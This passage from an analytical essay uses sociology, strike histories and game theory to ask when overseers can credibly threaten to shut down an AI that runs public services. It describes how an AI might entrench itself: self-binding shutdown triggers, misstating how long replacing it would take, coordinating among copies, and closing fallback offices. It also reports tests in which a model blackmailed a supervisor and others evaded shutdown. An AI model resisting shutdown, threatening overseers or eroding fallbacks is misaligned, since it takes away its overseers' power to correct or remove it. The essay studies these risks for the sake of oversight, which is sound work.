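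The German sociologist Max Weber, in "Bureaucracy", a chapter of *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968), argued that the governed "cannot dispense with or replace the bureaucratic apparatus once it exists". Officials have expert training, specialised tasks and skill from long practice. If somebody stops their work by force, the result is chaos that improvised replacements can hardly control. This is close to premise 2 of the argument about empty threats, with officials in place of AI.

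A few pages later, Weber denies that being indispensable is enough to give officials power. If it were decisive, he writes, "the equally 'indispensable' slaves ought to have held this position of power" wherever an economy ran on slave labour. He also rejects the expectation, held by some in the labour movement, that industrial workers' economic importance would make them politically strong. He thinks nobody can settle in advance whether officials will gain power in a particular state.

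The two claims fit together because an indispensable apparatus can strengthen whoever commands it. An individual official can neither start the apparatus nor stop it. Weber observes that an occupying army need only replace the top officials and the rest will carry on. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to find that the ministers he had made dependent on him kept working as if nothing had happened. If an AI obeyed anyone with the right credentials, the leverage would likewise belong to whoever held them, whether a minister, a supplier or a thief. But Weber was relying on officials' habit of "painstaking obedience", which a misaligned AI might not have.

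Weber thought officials are normally very powerful, but because of what they know rather than because they are indispensable. He described the politician in charge of them as a "dilettante facing the expert", and said officials protect their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, even from parliaments. This may be the more worrying part of his account for an AI administration. Overseers might have to ask the AI how long replacing it would take, and an answer of "three years" could deter them from trying even if it were false.

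### Dependence in both directions

The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned the question into a rule. He objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom, because power belongs to a relation between two parties. In his theory, B depends on A more the more B wants something that A controls, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. The rule is then:

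power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Dependence usually runs both ways, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B. A's advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A. If the two are equal, neither has an advantage, but each may still have a great deal of power over the other.

The rule can explain Weber's example of the slaves. Slave owners depended on slaves as a group, but an owner could usually replace any one of them, and each slave depended on the owner for food and for life. Slaves could also rarely form a coalition and act as one, which is one of four ways Emerson lists for weaker parties to correct an imbalance. The weaker party can also want what the stronger party provides less, find another source of it, or give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, for example by granting it status. Overseers who depended on an AI could reduce their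 dependence by accepting a reduced service or using a fallback.

An AI administration depends on its overseers for computers, electricity, access to bank accounts and legal authority. This dependence matters even if the AI doesn't care about its own survival. A benefits system that steers towards closing claims can't close any once somebody halts it, so it still depends on its overseers. They can influence it with threats only if it takes account of what they might do, but they can halt or alter it either way.

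Emerson gives no units for power or dependence, and he leaves it to experiments to show how wanting something and lacking alternatives combine to create dependence. His rule therefore cannot predict who will win a dispute. It also describes potential power. A party may be unwilling to use that power, and others may not believe a threat to use it.

### The strike that failed to stop the planes

On 3 August 1981, air traffic controllers in the United States went on strike for a $10,000 raise, a 32-hour week and full retirement benefits after 20 years. The strike was illegal because they were federal employees. About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System*. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, puts the number at nearly 13,000, of whom 1,650 soon returned, so the board's figure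 probably excludes those who came back.

The strikers expected the airlines to stop flying and the government to give in. "I thought Reagan was bluffing," one of them said. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return to work, then fired the 11,350 who did not.

He could do so because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed the controllers, had been openly preparing for a strike for at least two years. *Technology as Strikebreaker* (Hamlin, 1985) describes its contingency plan. The FAA cut scheduled airline flights to 75% of the usual number nationwide and halved them at 23 major airports. At first it also barred most small aircraft from flying under its guidance. It then used computers to spread the remaining flights evenly over the day. This reduced the number of controllers needed by more than the cut in flights alone would have, because the FAA had always employed enough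 for the busiest hours. Before the strike, its administrator had estimated that staffing for those hours left the agency with 2,000 to 3,000 too many controllers. Without the peaks, one controller could handle airspace that two or more had shared.

About 5,700 controllers were still at work. Some 3,000 supervisors, who already directed traffic at busy times, now did it full-time. In the months before the strike, the FAA had recertified more than a thousand managers who had once been controllers. The armed forces lent about 800 controllers, and the FAA closed 70 quieter towers to free their staff for other sites. Everyone worked 60-hour weeks in August.

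The safety board found that the system could handle between 75% and 83% of the scheduled commercial traffic it had carried before the strike, and that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure to do so. But the board's investigation covered only August and September. Hamlin reports that the board expected the long hours to wear down the staff, and that it noted many sites had lost their emergency backup because supervisors were directing traffic themselves.

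Rebuilding the workforce took far longer. McLure (1986), in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*, testimony for Congress's audit office, reports that the number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 3,400 and had recovered only to about 8,300 by September 1985. The FAA wanted a smaller workforce than before, but it was also missing its own target, since 66% of its controllers were fully qualified and it wanted 75%. It lifted the last special limits on traffic in December 1983. In 1985, at the centre that handles long-distance flights around New York, 158 fully qualified controllers were doing the work of 344, with more traffic than in 1981 and 54,000 hours of overtime a year.

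The strikers were right that nobody could replace their skills quickly, but they overestimated how much of the service the country needed at once. Travellers could put up with losing a quarter of their flights, and the FAA could supply the rest almost immediately.

The strikers also seem to have underrated their own dependence on the FAA. It employed nearly all the country's civilian controllers, so those it dismissed had few other places to use their skills. When the audit office surveyed them for *FAA Staffing* (1986), only 4% were working as controllers, mostly for the armed forces, and 70% were earning less than the FAA would have paid them. More than 90% wanted to come back. Rehiring them would have shortened the crisis, because controllers who won their jobs back on appeal needed four to six months to requalify, while new recruits needed about three years. But about 60% of the workforce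 at the time opposed rehiring any of the strikers, and the government preferred to train new recruits.

### The strike that shut the power stations

In May 1974 a power-sharing executive of unionists and Irish nationalists governed Northern Ireland. The Ulster Workers' Council, an alliance of loyalist trade unionists, paramilitaries and politicians, wanted to destroy the executive and a proposed institution linking Northern Ireland with the Republic of Ireland. Loyalists were hard-line Protestants who wanted to stay British. The council called a general strike and backed it with widespread intimidation, and the executive collapsed within a fortnight (Aveyard, 2015, *'We couldn't do a Prague'*).

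Most people went to work on the first morning of the Ulster Workers' Council strike, according to *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994). But power workers had already reduced the electricity supply. Cuts began at 7am, and by lunchtime several large factories had closed for lack of power, according to The Irish News article *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. A few hundred workers in key jobs could send home thousands who had not joined the strike. Roadblocks and threats kept many more away from work.

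*May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), a review by the Department of Commerce, the ministry in charge of energy, explains why the government's emergency plan for the power stations failed. Soldiers would have taken over the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs while technical middle managers stayed at their posts. The army found enough troops to start at 48 hours' notice. But once people began discussing the idea in public, the middle managers at Belfast and at Ballylumford, the largest station still running, signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops came in. The strikers also said they would keep essential services going only if troops stayed out, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Workers back down on Ulster stoppage*.

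The chairman and the engineering director of the electricity service advised that soldiers and senior managers could not do the job by themselves, and that no one could protect the power lines from sabotage. Ministers decided against sending in the troops. After the strike, the army looked into training soldiers for every vital role and first estimated that this would take at least two years and might still not be enough.

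Running at reduced volume saved the FAA, which could choose which flights to cancel, but it did little for the executive. The stations were producing about 40% of the normal load. The Department of Commerce knew that the network could not supply homes and farms while factories went without, although the strikers imagined it could. Every district therefore lost power in turn, and by the end of the strike there was a critical shortage of generators for pumping water and sewage.

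The executive could not secure even a partial substitute. At Coolkeeragh, a power station near Derry, about 40% of the staff were still reporting for work, most of them Catholics. The minister of commerce, John Hume, told his colleagues that if these people were allowed to work, Ballylumford would close completely, according to the historian Eamon Phoenix in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*. Because of this threat, using the willing workers at Coolkeeragh would have lost the executive more electricity than it gained.

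The Department of Commerce was reviewing a failure in its own area of responsibility, so it had some reason to stress what was impossible. Others blamed a lack of will. Aveyard cites William Whitelaw, who had negotiated most of the settlement under the previous British government and thought the new government cared less about it. The politician Paddy Devlin argued that the authorities' refusal to arrest the people responsible made thousands of the executive's supporters change sides. These explanations are compatible with the technical one, because a government that doubted whether the executive was worth saving would have been less willing to risk putting soldiers in power stations.

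### The same power station three years later

In May 1977 loyalists led by Ian Paisley called another strike. They wanted tougher action against the Irish Republican Army and a return to majority rule in Northern Ireland, which would have meant unionist rule. The Ballylumford power station now supplied about two thirds of the electricity, and its workers refused to shut it down as long as other workers ignored the strike, according to Lynn's *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*. The strike collapsed in under two weeks.

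The strike had much less support than the one in 1974. The largest unionist party and the Orange Order, a Protestant brotherhood, told people to go to work, and a meeting of shipyard workers voted heavily against the strike, according to the CAIN archive's chronology. Police recorded about 1,000 complaints of intimidation in three days, but this time the threats made many workers more determined to stay at work. In *Determined planning to defeat Paisley*, Phoenix quotes the officials' verdict that the strikers "had no single, clear objective" to unite unionists. The officials also thought men were more afraid of losing their jobs than in 1974. In Emerson's terms, the workers had become more dependent on their employers.

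The government was better prepared and more determined, and the army had plans to seize oil refineries and other key sites. But its emergency fuel plan would have delivered only a quarter of the normal petrol supply. Electricity mattered as much as before, and the workers at the Ballylumford power station were probably almost as hard to replace. The station gave Paisley no leverage because they would not close it for him. This comparison is better evidence about the effects of unity and political support than the American strike, because the controllers lacked nearly every advantage at once. The FAA had substitutes, a third of the workforce stayed on, and neither the public nor most airline pilots backed the strikers.

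### Which of these advantages an AI would have

The FAA's best substitutes had done the job before. Its supervisors and managers had once been controllers, and the armed forces trained their own controllers. A government that gives its casework to AI stops producing people with this kind of experience, and after ten years its supervisors may never have decided a claim themselves. Controllers who returned after an absence, in some cases of more than three years, requalified in a fraction of the time a recruit needed, which suggests that former officials would remain useful for some time. So a state would probably find it much easier to remove an AI in its third year of service than in its fifteenth.

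Some services could also run at reduced volume. A benefits agency could keep paying last month's amounts and postpone its reviews, much as the DVLA put lorry and bus drivers first during the pandemic, but an ambulance service can't postpone emergencies. Reducing a service takes a working system for deciding who goes first. When the FAA cut flights in 1981, it still had the computers that spread them out. If the same AI handled both the cases and the scheduling, shutting it down would also remove the overseers' means of rationing the service.

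An AI has no vote, church or neighbours, so it would start with less political support than the loyalists had, though its users might supply some. In 1974 many people went to the strikers' headquarters to ask for fuel, and people in responsible positions told the strikers which users were essential. The Department of Commerce thought this helped make the strike committee a credible authority. An AI that decided whose claim to pay first would have a similar role from the beginning, without having had to threaten anyone.

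Ministers who halted a benefits system that seemed to be working would also find it harder to blame somebody else than ministers facing a strike. In a strike the workers stop the service, and the government can try to turn the public against them, whereas in a shutdown the overseers stop it themselves. Even in a strike the government may not escape blame. Anderson found that many Protestants ended up blaming the executive in 1974, although the strikers had plainly caused the power cuts.

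The largest difference between AI systems and human strikers may be unity. Thousands of controllers refused to join the strike and hundreds more gave up within two days, and in 1977 the workers at a single power station helped to defeat a campaign. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so if the copy that pays pensions would resist removal, the copy that dispatches ambulances probably would too. The copies also wouldn't face financial hardship like that of the dismissed controllers, 13% of whom lost their homes.

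But acting together takes more than acting alike. For the threat over Coolkeeragh to work, people at Ballylumford had to know what was happening at another station and be ready to respond. Copies of an AI would need to communicate, or to predict one another well enough to coordinate without communicating. They would also have different instructions and records, which might lead them to behave differently. A government could make coordination harder by cutting the connections between agencies or by using models from several companies, although models trained in similar ways might still share a fault.

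The sameness of a model's copies also helps overseers. Engineers can put one copy through thousands of simulated removals and learn something about all the others, whereas the FAA could not find out how 17,272 people would behave by questioning one of them. The tests are informative only if the copy behaves in them as it would at work.

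## When a threat to shut down is believed

The striking controller who thought Reagan was bluffing had misjudged how much the government would lose by firing the strikers. If the planes had stopped flying, as the strikers expected, Reagan's threat might well have been a bluff. Whether anyone should believe overseers who threaten to switch off an AI also depends on what they would lose by doing it.

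### Threats, warnings and bluffs

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If a man threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window, the companion can ignore him as long as the man still has a choice about carrying out the threat. A householder who says she will call the police about a trespasser is giving what Schelling calls a warning, because she would want to call them anyway.

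A threat is credible if the party making it would prefer to carry it out when defied. Either that party would have wanted to act anyway, which makes the threat really a warning, or it has changed its own incentives. A credible threat does not have to hurt the other side more than the side making it. Schelling sees no harm in a very large threat unless its size makes it hard to believe, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Few people would believe a minister who threatened to close every public service because an AI was asking some claimants for too many documents.

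The German economist Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a formal test. Game theorists already had the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Suppose the overseers' strategy is to shut the AI down if it disobeys, and the AI's strategy is to obey. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, and the overseers never have to carry out the threat. But if the AI did disobey, they would weigh the harm of a shutdown and reconsider. Selten therefore required each player's strategy to be the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) introduced the name "subgame perfect" for equilibria that pass this test.

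Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Mäler said in *Award ceremony speech* that threats are often empty "because it is not in the player's interest to carry them out". Myerson (2009) writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Selten had noticed Schelling was asking how people commit themselves to threats, a problem that the game theory of the time assumed away.

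### Paying 95 to avoid 45

For overseers, the test applies after they have told the AI to change its behaviour and it has not done so. Their threat is credible if

expected harm of keeping the AI > cost of removing it.

Suppose an AI runs three functions, and the overseers can measure money, hardship and deaths in a single arbitrary unit. The figures are invented.

| Function | Cost of removing the AI at once | Expected harm of keeping it |
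|---|---|---|
| Payments | 60 | 20 |
| Emergency response | 30 | 10 |
| Licensing | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 95 | 45 |

If the overseers can only remove the AI everywhere at once, a threat to do so would not be credible, because they would lose 95 to avoid losing 45. They could credibly threaten to remove it from licensing alone, where they would lose 5 to avoid losing 15.

The expected harm depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned and how far ahead the overseers look:

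expected harm = probability of misalignment × harm per year if misaligned × number of years.

The total of 45 could come from a probability of 30%, harm of 50 a year and a horizon of three years. Changing the probability gives these results:

| Probability of misalignment | Expected harm over three years | Years before expected harm exceeds 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 19 |
| 30% | 45 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 90 | 3.2 |
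| 90% | 135 | 2.1 |

Over three years, the threat becomes credible once the probability that the AI is misaligned passes about 63%. If the horizon is short enough, the threat is not credible even when misalignment is certain. A minister who faces an election in 18 months, and counts only the harm before then, would compare a harm of 75 from leaving the AI running with 95 from shutting it down, and would leave it running even though she knew it was misaligned. A series of short-term decisions can also allow more harm than a shutdown would cause. At a probability of 30%, three successive ministers who each looked three years ahead would compare 45 with 95 and do nothing, and the expected harm over their nine years would be 135.

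A longer horizon does not always make removal worthwhile. If the substitute costs 5 units a year more to run than the AI did, then at a probability of 30% the overseers gain 10 units a year from removing the AI. They would need nine and a half years to recover the 95, and at a probability of 10% they would never recover it.

The relevant probability is the one the overseers would hold after the AI had defied them, because ignoring a clear and lawful order is evidence against the AI. If defiance raised their estimate from 30% to 70%, the expected harm over three years would rise to 105, and a threat that had looked empty would become credible. Defiance can raise their estimate only if they see it. A benefits AI that stopped asking for documents but found another way to delay the same claims might not raise it at all.

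A small chance of a catastrophe can also reverse the result. A 1% chance that keeping the AI leads to a permanent loss worth 10,000 units adds 100 to the expected harm, raising it to 145. Most of the harm from removing the AI ends when a substitute works, whereas a permanent loss continues beyond any time horizon and may include losing the power to remove the AI later. Gruetzemacher accepts this reasoning in the extreme case. The most severe class of response in Gruetzemacher's framework would shut down power and production to prevent an existential outcome, even though this would do catastrophic damage to the public.

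But in the example, the two sides would be equal at a chance of 0.5%, so the decision could depend on whether the chance is 0.4% or 0.6%, and nobody knows how to measure that. Some of the harm from a shutdown is also permanent, such as the deaths of people who couldn't get an ambulance.

### Tying the minister's hands

Overseers might make a shutdown threat believable by binding themselves in advance. Schelling mentions trucks with a sign saying the driver does not control the alarm and lock system, so a robber has nothing to gain by threatening the driver. A legislature could similarly pass a law that automatically ended an AI's authority once its error rate passed 5%, regardless of the minister's view at the time.

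Such a law helps only if it makes backing down worse for the overseers than carrying out the threat. In the example, they lose 95 by carrying it out and 45 by backing down, so the law would have to add a penalty of more than 50, through lawsuits, disgrace or lost office. But a legislature that can pass a law can usually amend it, and it would have good reason to. Schelling points out that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment. Here, undoing it would let the AI stay in operation and the pensions go out.

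Commitments also need precise limits. If the limits are vague, both sides will look for a way to agree that nobody has crossed them. Schelling therefore advises attaching a threat to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones. But a misaligned system can learn from a precise limit exactly how far it can go. The AI that wears claimants down would never trigger an alarm based on the agency's own two measures, because both improve.

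Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like trading halts on a stock exchange, for accidental loss of control. For an AI that deliberately undermines control, the same framework relies on people to authorise each escalation, because such an AI would adapt to the response. Circuit-breakers are also supposed to be quick to reset, but an agency without a fallback could restore its service quickly only by switching the distrusted AI back on. Legal commitments, discussed in later sections, can change some of this, but a statute does not by itself make a shutdown less disruptive.

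### Rocking the boat

Overseers who cannot credibly promise a shutdown may still be able to create a risk of one. Schelling calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If one of two people in a boat says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other will not believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, the other may well row, because the boat could capsize even though neither wants it to. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Schelling's award lists among his findings that uncertain retaliation is more credible and more efficient than certain retaliation.

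A threat to shut down the AI is believable only if part of the decision is outside the control of whoever makes the threat. If a minister says only that she may shut the AI down, the choice is still hers, and everyone can work out that she would keep it running. She could instead ask a court to rule on whether the AI's authority is lawful, without knowing how the court would decide. She could also order live drills in switching services away from the AI, knowing that they might go wrong.

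The AI is already causing harm, and it is harder for the overseers to make it stop by threats than it would have been to keep it from starting. Schelling observes that such a threat often requires starting the punishment and continuing until the other side complies. Suppose each month of defiance carried a 2% chance of a complete shutdown. If the AI complied after six months, the overseers would have run an 11% risk, an expected loss of about 11 units, to avoid most of the 45 units of expected harm. If it complied only after two years, the risk would reach 38%.

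Schelling was writing about two governments that both dreaded nuclear war. An AI might not dread a shutdown, and it would not get tired or face an election while it waited. The people at risk would mostly be pensioners and patients, who had no say. If the overseers could call off the drills or withdraw the court case at any time, each side would try to outlast the other, and the overseers would probably give way first.

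### Reputation and temperament

A government that expects to deal with many AI systems might shut one down at a loss to deter the others. Selten identified a problem with this reasoning, the chain-store paradox. A chain has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Fighting early seems sensible because it could frighten off later rivals, but in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will not fight there. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the second-last town achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

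*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a little doubt about whether the chain likes price wars is enough for its reputation to deter rivals again. Suppose rivals think there is a one in ten chance that it does, and each would gain half a unit from opening unopposed and lose half a unit in a price war. Rivals then stay away until only three towns are left, however many there were to begin with. Even a chain that dislikes price wars would fight an early challenger, because giving way once would show rivals that it dislikes them.

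The model assumes a long series of similar contests, each with a loss small enough to bear. Shutting down an AI administration at a loss of 95 doesn't fit either assumption, and a government that did it might lose office before it could use its new reputation. For that reputation to deter the next AI, the AI would also have to know about the shutdown and see its own case as similar. Schelling advises splitting a large threat into small ones and carrying out the first few, but overseers can do this only if they can remove the AI in parts.

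Some leaders would ignore the arithmetic, perhaps because they are angry or believe that no machine should be able to defy an elected government. In the chain-store model, a reputation for enjoying the fight is what deters rivals. Schelling adds that even calm governments are unpredictable in a crisis, when a decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies are ready. An AI therefore could not be sure that ministers would act on their narrow interest.

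Leaders' temperament can also protect the AI, as when ministers have staked their reputations on it and are reluctant to shut it down. A reputation for rashness can weaken a threat too, because the AI has no reason to obey a leader who might shut it down whatever it does.

### When the AI makes the threat

Suppose the benefits AI told officials that it would stop all payments if they took away its power to demand documents. This threat has to pass the same test. If the system steers towards closing claims, it would do better to accept the restriction and go on closing most of them than to stop work and close none, so its threat would be as empty as the minister's. It could try to bind itself, for instance by installing a program that halted payments whenever somebody changed its permissions. Software may be better at this than cabinets are, because a program runs as written. But the program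 would deter the officials only if they knew about it, and once they knew, they could have engineers try to disable it.

Making the threat would also be evidence that the AI is misaligned. If it raised the overseers' estimated probability of misalignment from 30% to 90%, the expected harm over three years would rise from 45 to 135. They would then prefer a complete shutdown, at 95, to keeping the AI. An explicit threat could therefore end the overseers' reluctance to shut the system down, which had been protecting it.

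AI models have made explicit threats in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was going to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is evidence that a model can make a threat without anyone asking for one, but the threat was blackmail against one person. It did not depend on the public needing the model, and the model could have carried it out with a single email. Withholding pensions from a million people would be far more visible, and the experiment does not show that a model would attempt it.

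The AI may not need to threaten anyone, because overseers who compare 95 with 45 will hold back from shutting it down anyway. Without a threat, they get no new evidence, so their estimate stays at 30%.

Silent leverage can achieve less than a successful threat. It keeps the AI in place but cannot by itself win the AI a larger budget or control of another agency, because nobody has asked for anything. It also disappears when the figures change, for example when the overseers train enough staff to bring the cost of removal below 45.

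An AI system can also discourage shutdown through advice, which falls between silence and an open threat. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a behaviour called "shutdown avoidance", in which a model argues against a user's idea of replacing or scaling back an AI system by citing the risks of the transition, the money already spent, the loss of institutional memory or the users' dependence. In Schelling's terms these arguments are warnings, and they may be true. For example, an honest system asked about removing the AI from payments ought to mention the missed pensions.

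Overseers therefore cannot recognise shutdown avoidance from the AI's objections alone. They need an independent estimate of the harm a shutdown would cause. A false estimate from the AI could be hard to expose, because the usual way to measure the harm is to shut the system down.

### An AI indifferent to shutdown

So far the argument has assumed that the AI would rather keep running, as a system that steers towards closing claims might. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley on when this would be true. Under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is left alone, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

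Only the first kind of agent has anything to lose from a shutdown. Even that kind would ignore the threat if it treated each claim as a separate task and gave no weight to the future. Thorstad also objects to the assumption that most goals lead to self-preservation. An AI may have several goals, and one of them could be to respect what people want, which would be a reason to accept a shutdown.

The experiments are hard to interpret as evidence that models fear shutdown. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to keep answering between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers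 at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model.

A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more on hearing that news. The models seem to have been trying to finish their assigned task. If so, a threat of shutdown would influence them mainly because shutdown would stop them from finishing it. These models date from 2025, however, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Training could also produce a system that values survival for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a learning system can come to treat a useful step towards a goal as the goal itself. A threat would influence a system that came to value survival in this way more, but the system would also have more reason to disable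 the off switch.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers the opposite design, an AI whose main goal is to get itself switched off. It would sit inside a deliberately weak barrier with an off button on the other side, so that any dangerous ability would let it reach the button and shut down. As long as it could not reach the button, it would pursue a second goal of being helpful. Threatening to switch off such a system for misbehaving would encourage it to misbehave, so its overseers would have to promise shutdown as a reward for good work. That promise would be difficult to keep if the AI's work was paying pensions. Conitzer also worries that, if the design succeeds for years, people might come to depend completely on an AI that might later reach the button and shut itself down.

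## Ordinary dependence and deliberate entrenchment

Conitzer fears that after years of good service from an AI, people could come to depend on it completely without anybody wanting them to. Ordinary dependence of this kind grows from separate convenient decisions, with nobody aiming to make removal hard. In deliberate entrenchment, the AI, or people who gain from it, act to make removal more harmful. The harm can be the same in both cases. If stopping an AI would do 95 units of harm, the overseers' threat to stop it is equally weak whether the dependence came from ten years of sensible savings or from a plot.

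Barrett and colleagues report that writers on loss of control draw a similar distinction between active loss, in which an AI undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The two distinctions don't always match. A supplier that withholds an AI's manuals entrenches it even if the AI has done nothing to protect itself, so entrenchment can happen without active loss of control.

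### The unused paper route

Suppose a benefits agency asks its AI to find savings. Only 300 of the agency's 40,000 monthly claims still arrive on paper, and the AI recommends closing the paper office to save £400,000 a year. The estimate is correct, but the ten people in that office are the last in the agency who decide claims by hand, so closing it would also make the AI harder to replace.

An AI that aimed only to cut the budget and one that aimed to be irreplaceable would both recommend this closure. Officials could tell them apart by finding the smallest saving for which each would recommend closing an office. Engineers could give a copy of the AI a series of similar files, lower the saving each time, and note where it stops recommending closure. They would do this both for offices that could take over the AI's work and for offices that couldn't, such as a print room.

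Suppose the AI recommends closing a print room whenever that saves at least £50,000. If it uses the same threshold for the paper office, it gives the fallback no weight, and closing the office would be ordinary dependence. A threshold of £200,000 would suggest that it treats the fallback as worth keeping. It would be entrenchment if the AI recommended closing the paper office for no saving, or even at a loss, because it would be giving up money to get rid of its own substitute.

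The agency's past records allow a rougher version of this test. Suppose the AI has reviewed 40 little-used offices that offered similar savings, 20 of which could have served as fallbacks. If it recommended closing 18 of the fallbacks but only nine of the other offices, chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in 100 such reviews. The comparison could still mislead if the fallbacks were in older buildings that cost more to repair. The engineers' files have a different weakness, because an AI that recognised them as a test could answer as an honest system would.

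On the facts given, the paper office is a case of ordinary dependence, because the money is enough to explain the recommendation. The AI didn't mention the loss of the fallback, but nobody had asked about it, so its silence is weak evidence of entrenchment. A false answer to an official who did ask would be much stronger evidence.

The officials can decide whether to close the office without settling the motive. Suppose that closing it would make replacing the AI take 60 days longer, that each extra day would do £1 million of harm, and that the chance of having to replace the AI in any year is 1%. The expected loss from closing the office is then £600,000 a year, so they should keep it. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected loss would be £300,000 a year and closing the office would make sense. The motive matters more later, when they decide how far to trust the AI's reports on its own work.

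### How convenient decisions add up

An agency can lose most of its experienced staff without dismissing anyone. If it starts with 1,000 caseworkers, loses 8% of them each year and replaces none, it will have 659 after five years and 434 after ten. The savings show up in every budget, but the shortage of people who could take over causes problems only if the AI has to stop.

Those who stay may get worse at the work. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "enfeeblement" to mean people's growing dependence on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves, and class it among the risks that arise even if no AI system behaves badly. In the best-known measurement, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors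 found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the clinics adopted AI to 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the clinics. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics introduced AI, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) regards the study as a signal that needs testing, not as a demonstrated effect.

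A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last. However, the trial could have missed a moderate loss, since three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the final period.

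The Norwegian result is reassuring about skills that people keep using. Every doctor in the trial still handled the camera and judged what was on the screen. In an AI-run administration, an official might not decide any claims for ten years, and neither study measured the effect of that. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but the trial found no sign that it had taught them anything lasting. An agency that judged its junior staff by their work alongside the AI would therefore overestimate how well they could replace it.

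Old routes close because people stop using them. If the paper office in the example costs £400,000 a year whatever its workload, each form costs about £11 when 3,000 arrive every month and about £111 when only 300 do. At £111 a form, almost any finance department would propose closing the office, and the AI's advice would hardly matter.

Lawmakers may also rewrite the rules to suit the system. Once an AI decides claims within minutes, a legislature might give every applicant the right to a decision within 24 hours, and human staff who took over would be breaking the law by their second day. A benefit that changes every week with 40 details of a person's life would be easy for an AI to administer but impractical for staff to work out by hand. Rules like these shorten the time people can go without a service, whereas Britain lengthened it when it let drivers put off renewing their photocards.

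Demand can also grow beyond what the old staff could have handled. GovAI collected 84 possible AI-driven surges in demand. In one, some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The number of requests rose in 50 of the 84 cases, requests became longer or more complex in 76, and both happened in 42. These effects multiply, so if an office receives 55% more claims and each takes 50% longer to read, its workload is 2.3 times what it was.

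The evidence that AI caused these surges is suggestive. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, who compiled the collection, started with 2,288 services and kept those where an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for a change in demand. Officials did so in 58 of the 84 cases. But some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and the researchers make no claim about how much AI contributed. They judge the strain on governments so far to be moderate.

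How governments respond matters more for dependence than the size of the surge. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments brought in AI tools, nearly always for a single step such as sorting public comments. An agency that let AI process cases from start to finish would find it hard to go back, because removing its own AI would not reduce the public's use of AI.

### A faulty system with no replacement ready

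The British Post Office has kept its Horizon computer system running for years after a court condemned it. Branches use Horizon to record sales and balance their accounts, and the Japanese company Fujitsu runs it under a contract signed in July 1999. Faults in earlier versions made money seem to be missing from branches. Courts across the UK wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to Wise (2026), in *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*.

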